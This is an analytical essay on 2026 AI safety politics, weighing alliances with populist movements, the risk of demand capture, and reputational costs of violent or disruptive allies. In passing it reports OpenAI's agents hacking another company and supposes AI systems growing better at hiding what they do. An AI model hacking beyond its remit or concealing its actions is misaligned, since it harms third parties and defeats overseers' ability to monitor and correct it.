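Politicians may also respond to money because they fear it. Assemblyman Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in 2026. According to The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Leading the Future and its affiliates spent over $8 million to defeat him in the primary, after technology companies had promised to make an example of him. Other legislators will have noticed, and coalition supporters want politicians to be just as afraid of ignoring safety. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out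 AI demands for candidates*, reported in October that Guardrails Action had warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Advertising money can make such a threat credible, but members who vote on the issue make it more credible, and they are still there after the election.

### Who turns up

McCoy mainly argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that get involved will shape the result. If the safety movement doesn't take part in this kind of politics, he told Transformer, "its concerns will be left out". *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post promoting a group called Sapiens First, makes the related argument that the populist movement is happening regardless, so the only question is whether anyone can use it to do good.

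Public support puts less pressure on legislators when it isn't organised. In September 2026 the pollster David Shor said the importance voters gave AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Yet Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes him as ranking it 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results are compatible because people often call an issue important when a pollster names it, but still put twenty others ahead of it. Legislators can safely ignore such voters, but they find it harder to ignore a teachers' union or a network of churches, whose members already meet regularly and know how to call a representative.

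Safety advocates have also reached legislators without such a network. Zvi recounts how Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, planned to meet one representative in Washington in September 2026, and about six turned up with urgent questions. The meeting came shortly after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning, and a few weeks after reports on how OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. One congressman, Greg Casar, had already become worried about extinction from reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky.

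ControlAI, a British campaign group, is a more systematic example. It sends politicians cold emails and briefs them directly about extinction, although some people had advised it to talk about current issues instead. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation and superintelligence. The figures are the campaign's own, but they are good evidence that politicians will endorse the extinction argument without first hearing about jobs or children.

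These examples don't show that the same politicians would vote against their party or a major employer to pass a law. Politicians risk very little by supporting a campaign. The American meetings also followed frightening news, which advocates can prepare for but can't time. Even a sympathetic Congress may not be enough. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) suggests that Trump may be the only person whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a freeze on frontier development. On this view, persuading him will probably take a dramatic rise in public attention, with help from as many people with large audiences as possible.

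The argument that Congress writes laws for whoever turns up is awkward for the supporters who rely on it, because it implies that the groups with the most members will get most of what they want. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition, which is why some fear those concerns will drop out of it.

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that local activists may also lose interest in larger questions about AI once they have stopped a data centre in their own neighbourhood. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, told Transformer that the climate movement can combine local campaigns, protests and shareholder activism because everyone in it wants to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether the groups concerned about AI could ever agree on one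 goal, and suggested that they might if they met regularly to look for it.

### From jobs to loss of control

John Sherman is president of the AI Risk Network, which explains extinction risk to the public. He told Transformer that existential risk is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants safety advocates to run "full speed" towards people worried about their children or about data centres. More immediate worries about AI can lead logically to his own. For example, if AI can replace workers, it can perhaps also replace managers and officials, and then it isn't obvious who would still be in charge.

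Another version of the argument is that the coalition's members would share an opponent. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) is a LessWrong post by the manager of Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York, who is now a senior adviser at Guardrails Alliance. The post argues that any regulation that meaningfully reduces existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce AI companies' profits, so the companies will resist it. The labour movement and the populist left have long fought corporate power, and the post offers their methods to a safety movement that has mostly relied on persuasion.

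That is a good reason to expect a fight, but it doesn't show that the prospective allies want the same laws. Even if every law that reduces the risk also reduces profits, many laws, such as a tax on chatbot subscriptions, would reduce profits without reducing the risk. The post partly anticipates this objection by arguing that other harms, such as the denial of health benefits, job losses without compensation and chatbots in schools, make society less resilient to catastrophe. This is plausible for mass unemployment, which could leave a government too unstable to respond to an emergency, but it is hard to see how keeping chatbots out of schools would help contain an AI system that had escaped.

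There is some evidence that ordinary people connect these fears. In The New Republic, a candidate for Congress in rural Virginia recalls that people raised AI at every event in the first week, though the candidate had planned to avoid the subject for the first few months. Most people asked about children, scams or work. But a 73-year-old watermelon grower, while discussing fertiliser and diesel prices, asked about "these rogue bots" and said they might kill everyone. In Shor's polling, 80% of voters thought widespread job loss from AI was at least somewhat likely, and 64% thought the same of a threat to humanity's survival. Those shares add up to 144%, so at least 44% of voters must believe both. We can't tell from these figures whether either belief led to the other.

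Guardrails Alliance has looked for a connection in focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa. Shaunna Thomas of the group told Holzman, in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, that people were most opposed to data centres built specifically for AI, and that their frustration was partly about who gets to make the choices. The group has an interest in this finding, since it wants Democrats to campaign on it. The voters' complaint that billionaires control AI also differs from safety advocates' fear that nobody will control it. Public ownership of the AI companies could address the voters' complaint, but would not by itself make the systems any safer.

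The best evidence against the premise comes from the intellectual left, where many people intensely dislike AI but don't think it could ever be dangerous in this way. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples, including the writer Cory Doctorow's description of AI as a "spicy autocomplete machine". Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are burning through so much money, rather than for safety. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) says many on the left dismiss the alarm as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps to sell it. The article disagrees, and calls for confronting the danger through both organised labour and state regulation.

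Workers who are angry about AI might march at the same protest for different reasons, and those reasons seem to matter. A worker who expects to lose her job because AI will soon do it better already believes most of what she would need to believe to fear that humans will lose control of AI. One who expects to lose her job because her boss has fallen for fraudulent claims about AI believes nearly the opposite, and more campaigning about fraud will not bring her closer to the safety movement.

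### When an alliance is worth it

Much of this disagreement is about quantities, and a simple formula shows which ones matter. Give each possible law a safety value between 0, for a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk, and 1, for the best law the movement could hope for. An alliance is worthwhile if

(chance of passing with allies × value of that law) − costs of association > chance of passing alone × value of that law

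The costs of association, such as lost credibility with officials, have to be on the same scale as the values.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the movement has a 0.10 chance of passing a law by itself, and that the law would have a value of 0.8. Going alone then has an expected value of 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. If a coalition would raise the chance to 0.40, its law must have a value of at least 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20 to match that. Because the coalition makes a law four times as likely to pass, the movement can accept one with a quarter of the value and be no worse off, ignoring any harm from associating with its allies. If that harm is 0.04, the law needs a value of (0.08 + 0.04) / 0.40 = 0.30.

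The table, also invented, shows how much this depends on what allies add. Going alone is worth 0.08 in every row.

| Chance of passing with allies | Value needed, no costs | Value needed, costs of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

In the top row, allies add so little that the movement could not accept any compromise on the law once the alliance's downsides are counted. In the bottom row, it could accept a law with only a quarter of the original value.

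The coalition should be compared with the best the movement could do alone, which may be to seek a more modest law like SB 53. A modest law with a 0.60 chance of passing and a value of 0.15 is worth 0.09, slightly more than the ambitious law at 0.08. To match that, the coalition's law would need a value of about 0.23 instead of 0.20. The required value rises much more if critics are right that insiders could still pass a strong law. If the movement's chance of passing one alone were 0.30 instead of 0.10, going alone would be worth 0.24, and the coalition's law would need a value of 0.60.

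The formula also leaves out laws that could increase the risk, which a strong coalition would also make more likely to pass. Suppose the 0.40 chance is made up of a 0.30 chance of a decent law with a value of 0.4 and a 0.10 chance of a harmful one with a value of −0.3. The coalition is then worth 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09, which is barely better than going alone, even before subtracting its other downsides. A national data centre moratorium might be harmful in this way if it drove AI development into countries with weaker rules. Sanders's bill includes export controls to prevent this, but Transformer describes them as a stopgap at best.

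The formula also leaves out deals that the movement turns down. Leicht says prominent safety groups rejected the draft Great American AI Act, which offered safety rules in exchange for preemption. He thinks the draft's safety gains were real, though he grants there were reasons to hold out for something better. One of the groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan that did not mention the safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. An alliance built on opposition to preemption would make such a trade harder to accept, even if the terms improved.

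themayadecline expects a struggle lasting decades after the first law passes. A coalition that survived its first victory could defend the law against repeal and push for more, which is the most direct answer to the problem of fragile gains. Even a weak first law could then achieve more than its provisions alone would. But a weak law may satisfy most of the coalition's members, who would then stop campaigning.

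The formula also leaves out time. Shapira, who supports the Steinhausers' aims, doubts that incremental laws and data centre protests will lead to action quickly enough. Large coalitions usually take years to build. If dangerous systems arrive before the coalition's law takes effect, a higher chance of passing it helps very little.

Finally, the formula compares a coalition with the movement acting alone, which assumes that the populists would do nothing without the movement. If McCoy is right, they will get their own laws through Congress anyway. The movement would then have to ask how much safer it could make those laws, and an alliance might be worth joining even if it made no law more likely to pass.

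## Would a broad coalition drop catastrophic risk from its demands?

Joining a populist coalition can make its laws safer only if the safety movement keeps some say over the coalition's demands. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that it could. In a September 2025 essay against building a new popular movement for AI safety, he argued that advocates should expect movement capture, the takeover of a movement by people with other priorities. He was not arguing against joining an existing movement, but he assumed that any new one would have to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, because complicated arguments about loss of control had never attracted enough people. If these recruits could take over a movement that safety advocates had founded, they could even more easily keep control of one they had founded themselves.

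### Why Leicht expects capture

In Leicht's simple model of movements, members commit to some vague ideas and some specific demands, and they judge the movement by its progress on the demands. Changing a demand can then feel like a betrayal, and leaders who propose it risk infighting or a split. He therefore thinks a mass movement would struggle to keep up with AI, where the right demand depends on things like how good Chinese models are and how much computing power goes into running models rather than training them.

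One outdated demand Leicht cites is the compute threshold, a rule that applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of computing operations. Campaigners could once have built a movement around a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or around a pause at the level of GPT-4, but Leicht thinks either demand would be basically unworkable today. One reason is that training is becoming more efficient. If the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations takes about 4 × 10²³ after three years, and the rule no longer covers it. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it replies, and a training threshold doesn't count those operations. Stop AI's limit at GPT-4 would now cover most of the models that people use every day.

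Leicht contrasts this with the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single policy and won. He thinks nobody could easily have moved them on to another cause, and cites the weak results of the anti-EU party UKIP after the referendum. A commenter on Leicht's essay replied that much the same coalition had reassembled within a decade, with the same leader and similar grievances about migration and "control", and now argued that elites had thwarted Brexit. The commenter sees changing goals as often a strength of populist movements, and thinks a movement to pause AI could keep expanding its goals too.

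The commenter conceded that this kind of expansion rarely leads to good policy, so much of Leicht's point still holds. The Brexit coalition moved to new goals that suited its members' existing grievances. An AI coalition could probably move from data centres to job losses in the same way, since the same companies are to blame for both. But specialists would have to propose any move from training thresholds to rules on how companies use models internally, and the members would have to trust them. A ban on superintelligence may suit a mass movement better because it is simple and doesn't depend on a numerical threshold that goes out of date, although somebody would still have to decide which systems it covers.

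Members of an AI safety movement also can't tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone agreed that the aim was fewer road deaths, which anyone could count. Some apparent victories in AI safety may even make things worse. For example, if public pressure persuades a company not to release a model, the company may keep using it internally, where outsiders know less about it.

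Campaigners could count other things instead, such as laws passed or models that outside experts have tested. The hacking incidents of 2026 gave them something visible to complain about. But the number of reported incidents could fall because companies disclose fewer of them, or because AI systems get better at hiding what they do, so incident counts are a much worse guide to safety than road deaths.

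Leicht also worries about vague demands. A movement has power over a politician if it can promise to reward a particular vote. The harder it is to connect a law to what the members want, the less believable the promise is, and the easier it is for the politician to please them with some other law. *Tell Congress to Act NOW to Establish Guardrails for AI* (LeftAction Team, 2026) promoted a petition with this weakness. The petition cited urgent warnings from people who develop the most advanced systems, and asked Congress to protect consumers and children, combat fraud and deepfakes, hold companies accountable, and require "appropriate safety testing". Congress could claim to have done most of this by passing a law on chatbots and deepfakes.

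Some populists have the same worry. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance told Holzman that she expects big technology companies to claim they always favoured regulation, while supporting policies that leave their power unchecked. Partners like her might help stop a sham law. However, they would be looking at whether a law limits the companies' power, and a law could do that without making the companies' systems less dangerous.

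Finally, Leicht argues that other causes are easier to win support for. When leaders can't explain what members should do about extinction, members who care about bias, the environment or inequality will have more practical suggestions. The movement then becomes what he calls an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Leaders can prevent this by sticking to one message, but he has already argued that AI safety has no message stable enough for that.

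Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that new allies would also get the facts wrong. He told Transformer that an alliance would bring in "passionate people who have a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding", and gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Such misunderstandings could affect what a coalition settles for, since people who think water is the main problem may be satisfied by a data centre that recycles its water. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab answers that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. She may be right about the public, but campaigners have little reason to correct a false claim that is bringing in supporters.

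John Sherman of the AI Risk Network objected in the comments on Leicht's essay. He asked whether any mass movement had ever succeeded without large numbers of people and the simplified messages they need, and said that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who gets to discuss the danger. Leicht replied that he welcomed public engagement and opposed only building it strategically. He argued that nobody needs to build a movement if the public is as ready as Sherman believes.

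An alliance can hardly make voters rank extinction lower, since it already comes last when pollsters give them a list of dangers. If McCoy is right that AI laws will reflect the concerns of whoever takes part, staying out would guarantee the result that Leicht fears. But an alliance could make catastrophic risk a lower priority within safety organisations, where it now comes first. If they spend most of their money and staff time on their allies' causes, nobody else is likely to take up the work they drop.

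### What coalitions asked for in 2026

Coalitions put their demands in writing, so we can check whether catastrophic risk has disappeared from them. It had a prominent place in a letter to Senate leaders published on 16 September 2026 by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Twenty organisations signed it. At least ten of them work mainly on other things, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and media, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They agreed that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and made three requests:

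- The government, rather than the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent experts should have to evaluate models before companies deploy them, including internally.
- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

Child safety requirements for chatbots appear near the end, in a list of other measures that deserve attention. If other causes had captured the agenda, child safety would have come first and advanced AI would have been in the closing list. The request for evaluation before internal deployment is also more technically careful than a general demand for testing before release.

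The signatories didn't say which models would count as advanced, who would write the standards or what would happen to a model that failed an evaluation. *Tell Congress*, a petition from Design It For Us, a youth group that also signed the letter, fills one of those gaps by asking that regulators have the authority to block dangerous models.

Leaving the technical details open partly solves Leicht's problem of demands that go out of date. A coalition could spend ten years demanding a regulator with the power to set standards, while specialists revised the standards every year. The danger is that Congress creates the regulator and a later administration lets it set weak standards. The coalition's members would have the law they marched for, and few would notice that the standards were weak.

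Signing a letter takes an organisation little effort, and the same organisations raise different concerns when someone else organises the letter. In June 2026 the progressive group Demand Progress and more than 130 others, including the service workers' union SEIU and the Center for Biological Diversity, asked Congress to reject the Great American AI Act. According to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, an adviser at Demand Progress listed the harms that state laws protect against. He mentioned suicides among minors, pornographic deepfakes, and the use of AI in decisions about health, jobs and the military, but not a loss of human control. In the letter itself, the groups objected that the bill would freeze state lawmaking for three years. Common Cause and Public Citizen signed both this letter and the September one.

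The summer's hacking incidents may explain the change between June and September, since politicians responded to them without waiting for a coalition letter. Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* reports that Senator Jon Ossoff called for inspectors in the leading AI companies and an international treaty, while Governor Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law that requires independent oversight and "kill switches". In the same period, Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay for a fund for workers affected by AI. Catastrophic risk got more attention that month even as attention to jobs grew.

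It may also matter who writes the first draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the September letter, had led another with the Center for Democracy and Technology a week earlier. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its process for reviewing frontier models before wider deployment. The request is modest but precise, and it concerns the most advanced systems.

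When populists write the text themselves, catastrophic risk gets less space. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are*, from about the time the group launched in June 2026, describes a "big tent" that includes AI safety researchers, union members and parents. Its six headings cover accountability, democracy, workers, children, local communities and sharing the benefits, but not catastrophic risk. The group does promise to support candidates who will pass "meaningful AI safety rules". The summer's incidents don't seem to have changed its priorities much, since the memo it sent to Democratic offices after the midterms concentrated on data centres and the power of AI companies. Thomas did tell Holzman that safety is "step one" and sharing the wealth is step two, but she was talking about limits on the companies' power as well as on the technology.

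The group's election spending is perhaps a better guide to its priorities than its website. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates: Aaron Flint in Montana, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez in California. It chose them from candidates backed by the AI industry's super PACs. Other politicians may learn from this that the industry's help can be a liability, which may well make them freer to regulate. But they could avoid being targeted by keeping their distance from the industry, without supporting any law on advanced AI. The spending therefore doesn't give them the specific incentive that Leicht says a useful movement must provide.

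Safety groups sometimes emphasise other causes too. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes a questionnaire that Public First Action sent to candidates, which covered children and jobs as well as transparency, whistleblowers and national security. An early advertisement in Tennessee promoted a bill on children's online safety. In April, AI safety organisations joined a letter asking Democrats to disavow endorsements from the super PAC Leading the Future. Tech Oversight Project's announcement of the letter, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), emphasised the super PAC's ties to Trump and the danger to children.

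The Future of Life Institute moved further from its own subject in May, when it signed a letter about workers' rights. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), it signed after the organisers had delivered the letter to Congress, so it can have had little effect on the text. These moves may be sensible favours to allies or ways to reach voters, and they don't prove capture. But they suggest that a safety group can choose to drift towards more popular causes even when it has plenty of money.

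### Narrow organisations instead

Leicht still wants safety advocates to seek public support, but through separate organisations that can each credibly speak for one constituency about the part of AI that affects it. Unions could campaign on work, for example, and artists on copyright. His model is Encode, which made progress by combining its identity as a youth organisation with legislation on child sexual abuse material. An organisation like this has a settled subject, so newcomers have less to take over. It can also provide political support repeatedly without being seen as mainly a front for AI safety.

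Encode's later record supports him. The group worked on the California and New York laws for advanced AI and signed the September letter, so a group with a narrow base can take up catastrophic risk without losing its identity. Design It For Us has done much the same. The September letter is closer to Leicht's proposal than to a mass movement, because twenty organisations kept their own members and programmes and agreed on one short text. It shows that a coalition of professional organisations can keep catastrophic risk among its demands, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a single populist movement with thousands of members.

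But narrow organisations don't fully avoid the problem. Leicht values them because they represent what their members believe, and most people don't join a union or an artists' group because they worry about extinction. If leaders spend much effort on it, they risk losing the credibility that made the group useful. Otherwise, the safety movement has to ask for their help again with every bill.

Separate groups are also easier to satisfy one at a time. Congress could offer parents a child-safety law and artists a copyright law, and then pass preemption with no strong rules for advanced AI. The campaign against data centres has a similar weakness. Supporters writing in Common Dreams, who also want a ban on superintelligence, say more than 500 organisations have called for a national moratorium. But their case rests largely on electricity prices, water and pollution. If a government dealt with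 those complaints, many members could leave the campaign before any vote on superintelligence.

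## What does association with extreme allies cost?

Allied organisations that stay separate can protect their own demands, but they still share a reputation. A partner can keep every promise in a joint letter and still embarrass the safety movement by doing something the letter didn't cover.

People call allies extreme for different reasons. Some allies have threatened or attacked someone. Others block roads or office entrances, which disrupts people's lives without injuring anyone. Still others use ordinary methods but hold views on immigration or elections that repel people whose help the movement needs. There are court documents about the violence and experiments on disruption, but the evidence about allies with repellent views is mostly opinion.

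### Violence and threats

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that an activist had purportedly made. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, the group that wants a permanent ban. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned any form of violence.

According to a criminal complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco owned by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, early on 10 April 2026. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that the fire caught an outside gate, and that less than an hour later Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, had written about "our impending extinction",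 and prosecutors say he was carrying a list of names and addresses of AI executives.

Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over the firebomb and state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender had already called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported from a hearing on 8 July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but that the defence was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. As of July, no court had ruled on what he did or why. Police were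 also unsure whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that they were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

Moreno-Gama had a thin connection to the organised movement. Over about two years he reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Posting there didn't make him a representative of PauseAI, which said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Associated Press' *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* reports that, according to his lawyer, he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI. But opponents can still link PauseAI to the attack by accurately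 saying that he posted on its server.

Transformer reports that AI specialists quickly condemned the attack, while Reddit and Instagram users joked about it or asked how to contribute to bail. This is a reason to worry about populist allies, since a mass movement would recruit from the same public. However, the jokes came from individuals, and the alleged attacker seems to have feared extinction, which is the safety movement's own concern, so avoiding populists would not have protected the movement from him. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house and then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

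The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem with one of its employees. It hired John Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said the right way to respond to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". The Center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that once the public learned companies were risking their lives for AI, it would be reasonable to shut it down.

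His explanation is believable, and the Center's decision is understandable. An organisation that tells people a few companies may soon kill everyone has to be unusually careful about what it seems to recommend. The Center could also dismiss him after two weeks without losing a bill. A coalition that depends on a partner for votes would find it harder to break with that partner. Sherman remains a prominent advocate as president of the AI Risk Network, so critics can still quote the clip against the wider movement.

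The number of people involved matters as well as who they are. If each supporter has a small chance *p* of doing something violent in a given year, and supporters act independently, the chance that at least one of *N* supporters does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* were 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), a group of 3,000 people would have about a 3% chance that a supporter commits a violent act that year, and a movement of 300,000 would have about a 95% chance. A movement large enough to worry politicians will probably have to answer for a supporter's violence eventually, even if nearly all of its supporters are peaceful.

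This doesn't mean that organising people makes them more violent. Most of those 300,000 would be worried about AI anyway, and Transformer suggests that politics gives angry people something better to do. It points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is somewhat reassuring but imperfect, because climate change happens over decades and has millions of contributors, whereas some AI researchers warn of catastrophe within a few years and blame a handful of famous companies. A desperate person could more easily believe that stopping one executive would help.

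So far it is hard to find lasting political damage from the April attack. Five months later, members of Congress had urgent questions for Nate Soares, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a majority of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing. Support might have been higher still without the attack, because OpenAI's hacking incident and an Anthropic researcher's resignation may have increased it in the meantime. An attack that killed someone could do much more political damage.

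Advocates may also feel less able to speak frankly after an attack, because any executive can then treat an accurate warning as incitement. In his response to the attack, quoted by Local News Matters, Altman acknowledged that criticism of AI came from sincere concern but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Few people would defend the tactics, but safety advocates would find the rhetoric harder to give up, because they believe that AI could kill everyone and that the public needs to hear it.

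### Disruptive tactics

Disruptive protest is much more common than violence in most movements, and researchers have studied its effects in more detail. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can help by drawing attention to a subject, so that "all boats rise", or do harm by tarnishing everyone. Three studies help explain how both can happen.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Trump. Some protests were moderate. Others were extreme, meaning that observers saw them as harmful to others or highly disruptive, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protest was extreme, and in five they also supported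 its central cause less. The researchers' explanation was that people thought the extreme actions immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and no longer saw them as people like themselves. The effect was largely independent of people's prior views on the issue.

Activists face a dilemma because the protests that turn people against them are often the ones that attract attention. A small group outside an AI company's office can hold a polite rally that few people hear about, or draw attention by barricading the door and make people dislike the group.

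In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the description of the other group varied. When the other group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more. A radical agenda did not have the same effect. The likely reason is that the moderate group seemed less radical next to people who destroyed property, so participants identified with it more.

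These results are compatible with the earlier ones because extreme protest can reduce support for the group that does it, and perhaps for the cause, while increasing support for more moderate groups. A barricade by Stop AI, for example, could make a safety institute seem more reasonable but make people less keen on stopping AI. Whether that helps the movement overall depends on whether it needs respectable negotiators more than public enthusiasm.

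The experiments measured people's opinions immediately after they read a short description. A 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability* looked at a real campaign. In November 2022, members of the British group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Overall, support for Friends of the Earth rose by only a few percentage points.

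The study had no control group, and a UN climate summit was under way the same week, so people who followed the news more closely than usual could have heard more about both organisations. Several authors, including Rogers, worked for Social Change Lab, which generally takes a favourable view of protest. Still, the result is in the direction the experiments would predict, and it comes from a protest that most people had heard of.

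Rogers's other example is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Social Change Lab found that the protests were unpopular but massively raised the profile of insulation, and credits them with helping moderate groups win policy changes. Insulate Britain, however, declared that its direct action had failed. Energy prices were also rising steeply at the time, which would have interested people in insulation even without the protests.

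Leicht argues that moderates benefit from radicals only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. That was easy in these studies because the experimenters described two separate groups to each participant, and Friends of the Earth had been a familiar name in Britain for about fifty years. Most people have never heard of any of the AI organisations, and two of those that reject violence and lawbreaking have names very similar to that of the group whose members barricade offices. In March 2026, protesters marched outside Anthropic's office under the name Stop the AI Race. They made the moderate demand that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did, but a voter who remembered a "Stop AI" activist threatening OpenAI could easily confuse the two groups.

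The groups also share people. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Nate Soares both spoke at that protest. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices and been a fellow at a programme that trains creators of AI safety content. Transformer also notes that many leading figures in AI safety share donors and speak at the same effective altruism conferences. None of this is improper. The flank studies measured perceptions, so a shared donor would matter only if people heard about it. But an industry with more than $20 million left over from one election can afford to publicise one. A legislator's staff may know the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI, but most voters probably don't, so the movement can't rely on passing Leicht's test with them.

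Even where moderates pass the test, the radical flank effect is a poor argument for an alliance. Moderates benefit from the contrast with radicals because the radicals exist, without having to meet them, fund them or sign anything. Working together would put that benefit at risk. The effect is a reason for moderates to spend less time denouncing non-violent radicals than they otherwise might.

Some tactics avoid much of the dilemma. A hunger strike like Trazzi's harms nobody but the striker and blocks no traffic, so it doesn't fit the definition of extreme protest used in the 2020 experiments. Trazzi chose a hunger strike because he thought a brief PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore. We can't tell from the three studies whether hunger strikes win sympathy or just seem strange.

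### Allies with repellent politics

Steve Bannon campaigns on AI through the conventional methods of broadcasting, speaking at events and lobbying, but he is a problematic ally because many people on the left regard the rest of his politics as dangerous. When he and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) called Bannon a fascist and accused Sanders of legitimising him. It made the same charge against the leaders of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, and the American Federation of Teachers.

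The article also objected to Amy Kremer, whose earlier organisation held the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol. Her newer organisation is Humans First, for which Alex McCoy was recruiting left-wing partners. Her history probably made some of them harder to recruit.

Sanders tried to limit the damage by keeping his distance from Bannon, but press coverage still presented them as partners. Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026) reports that Sanders's spokesperson said the two men were not coordinating and did not wish to appear together or share the stage. They spoke one after the other, which the socialist article treated as sharing a platform, and Il Foglio described them as having organised the assembly together. The socialist article names the Future of Life Institute as the organiser, which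 seems more likely, since its president, Max Tegmark, was master of ceremonies.

It is less clear how much this association hurt anyone. The World Socialist Web Site routinely attacks Democrats and union leaders from the left, so its angry response is weak evidence of what union members thought. Sanders's denial is stronger evidence, because he presumably expected some of his supporters to mind. But he and the union leaders still came, and more than 50 organisations joined the coalition launched there, so for these partners, at least, being associated with Bannon was unpleasant but tolerable.

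Association with extreme allies also harms the organiser. The same article mentioned a $100,000 grant that the Future of Life Institute offered in 2022 to a foundation created by the Swedish publication *Nya Dagbladet*, which has spread conspiracy theories about Jews. The institute says it rejected the grant after further checks and paid nothing, but critics were still using the offer against it four years later. An organisation that works with people from across politics will be accused of sympathy with all of them, and an old mistake of this kind makes the accusation easier to believe.

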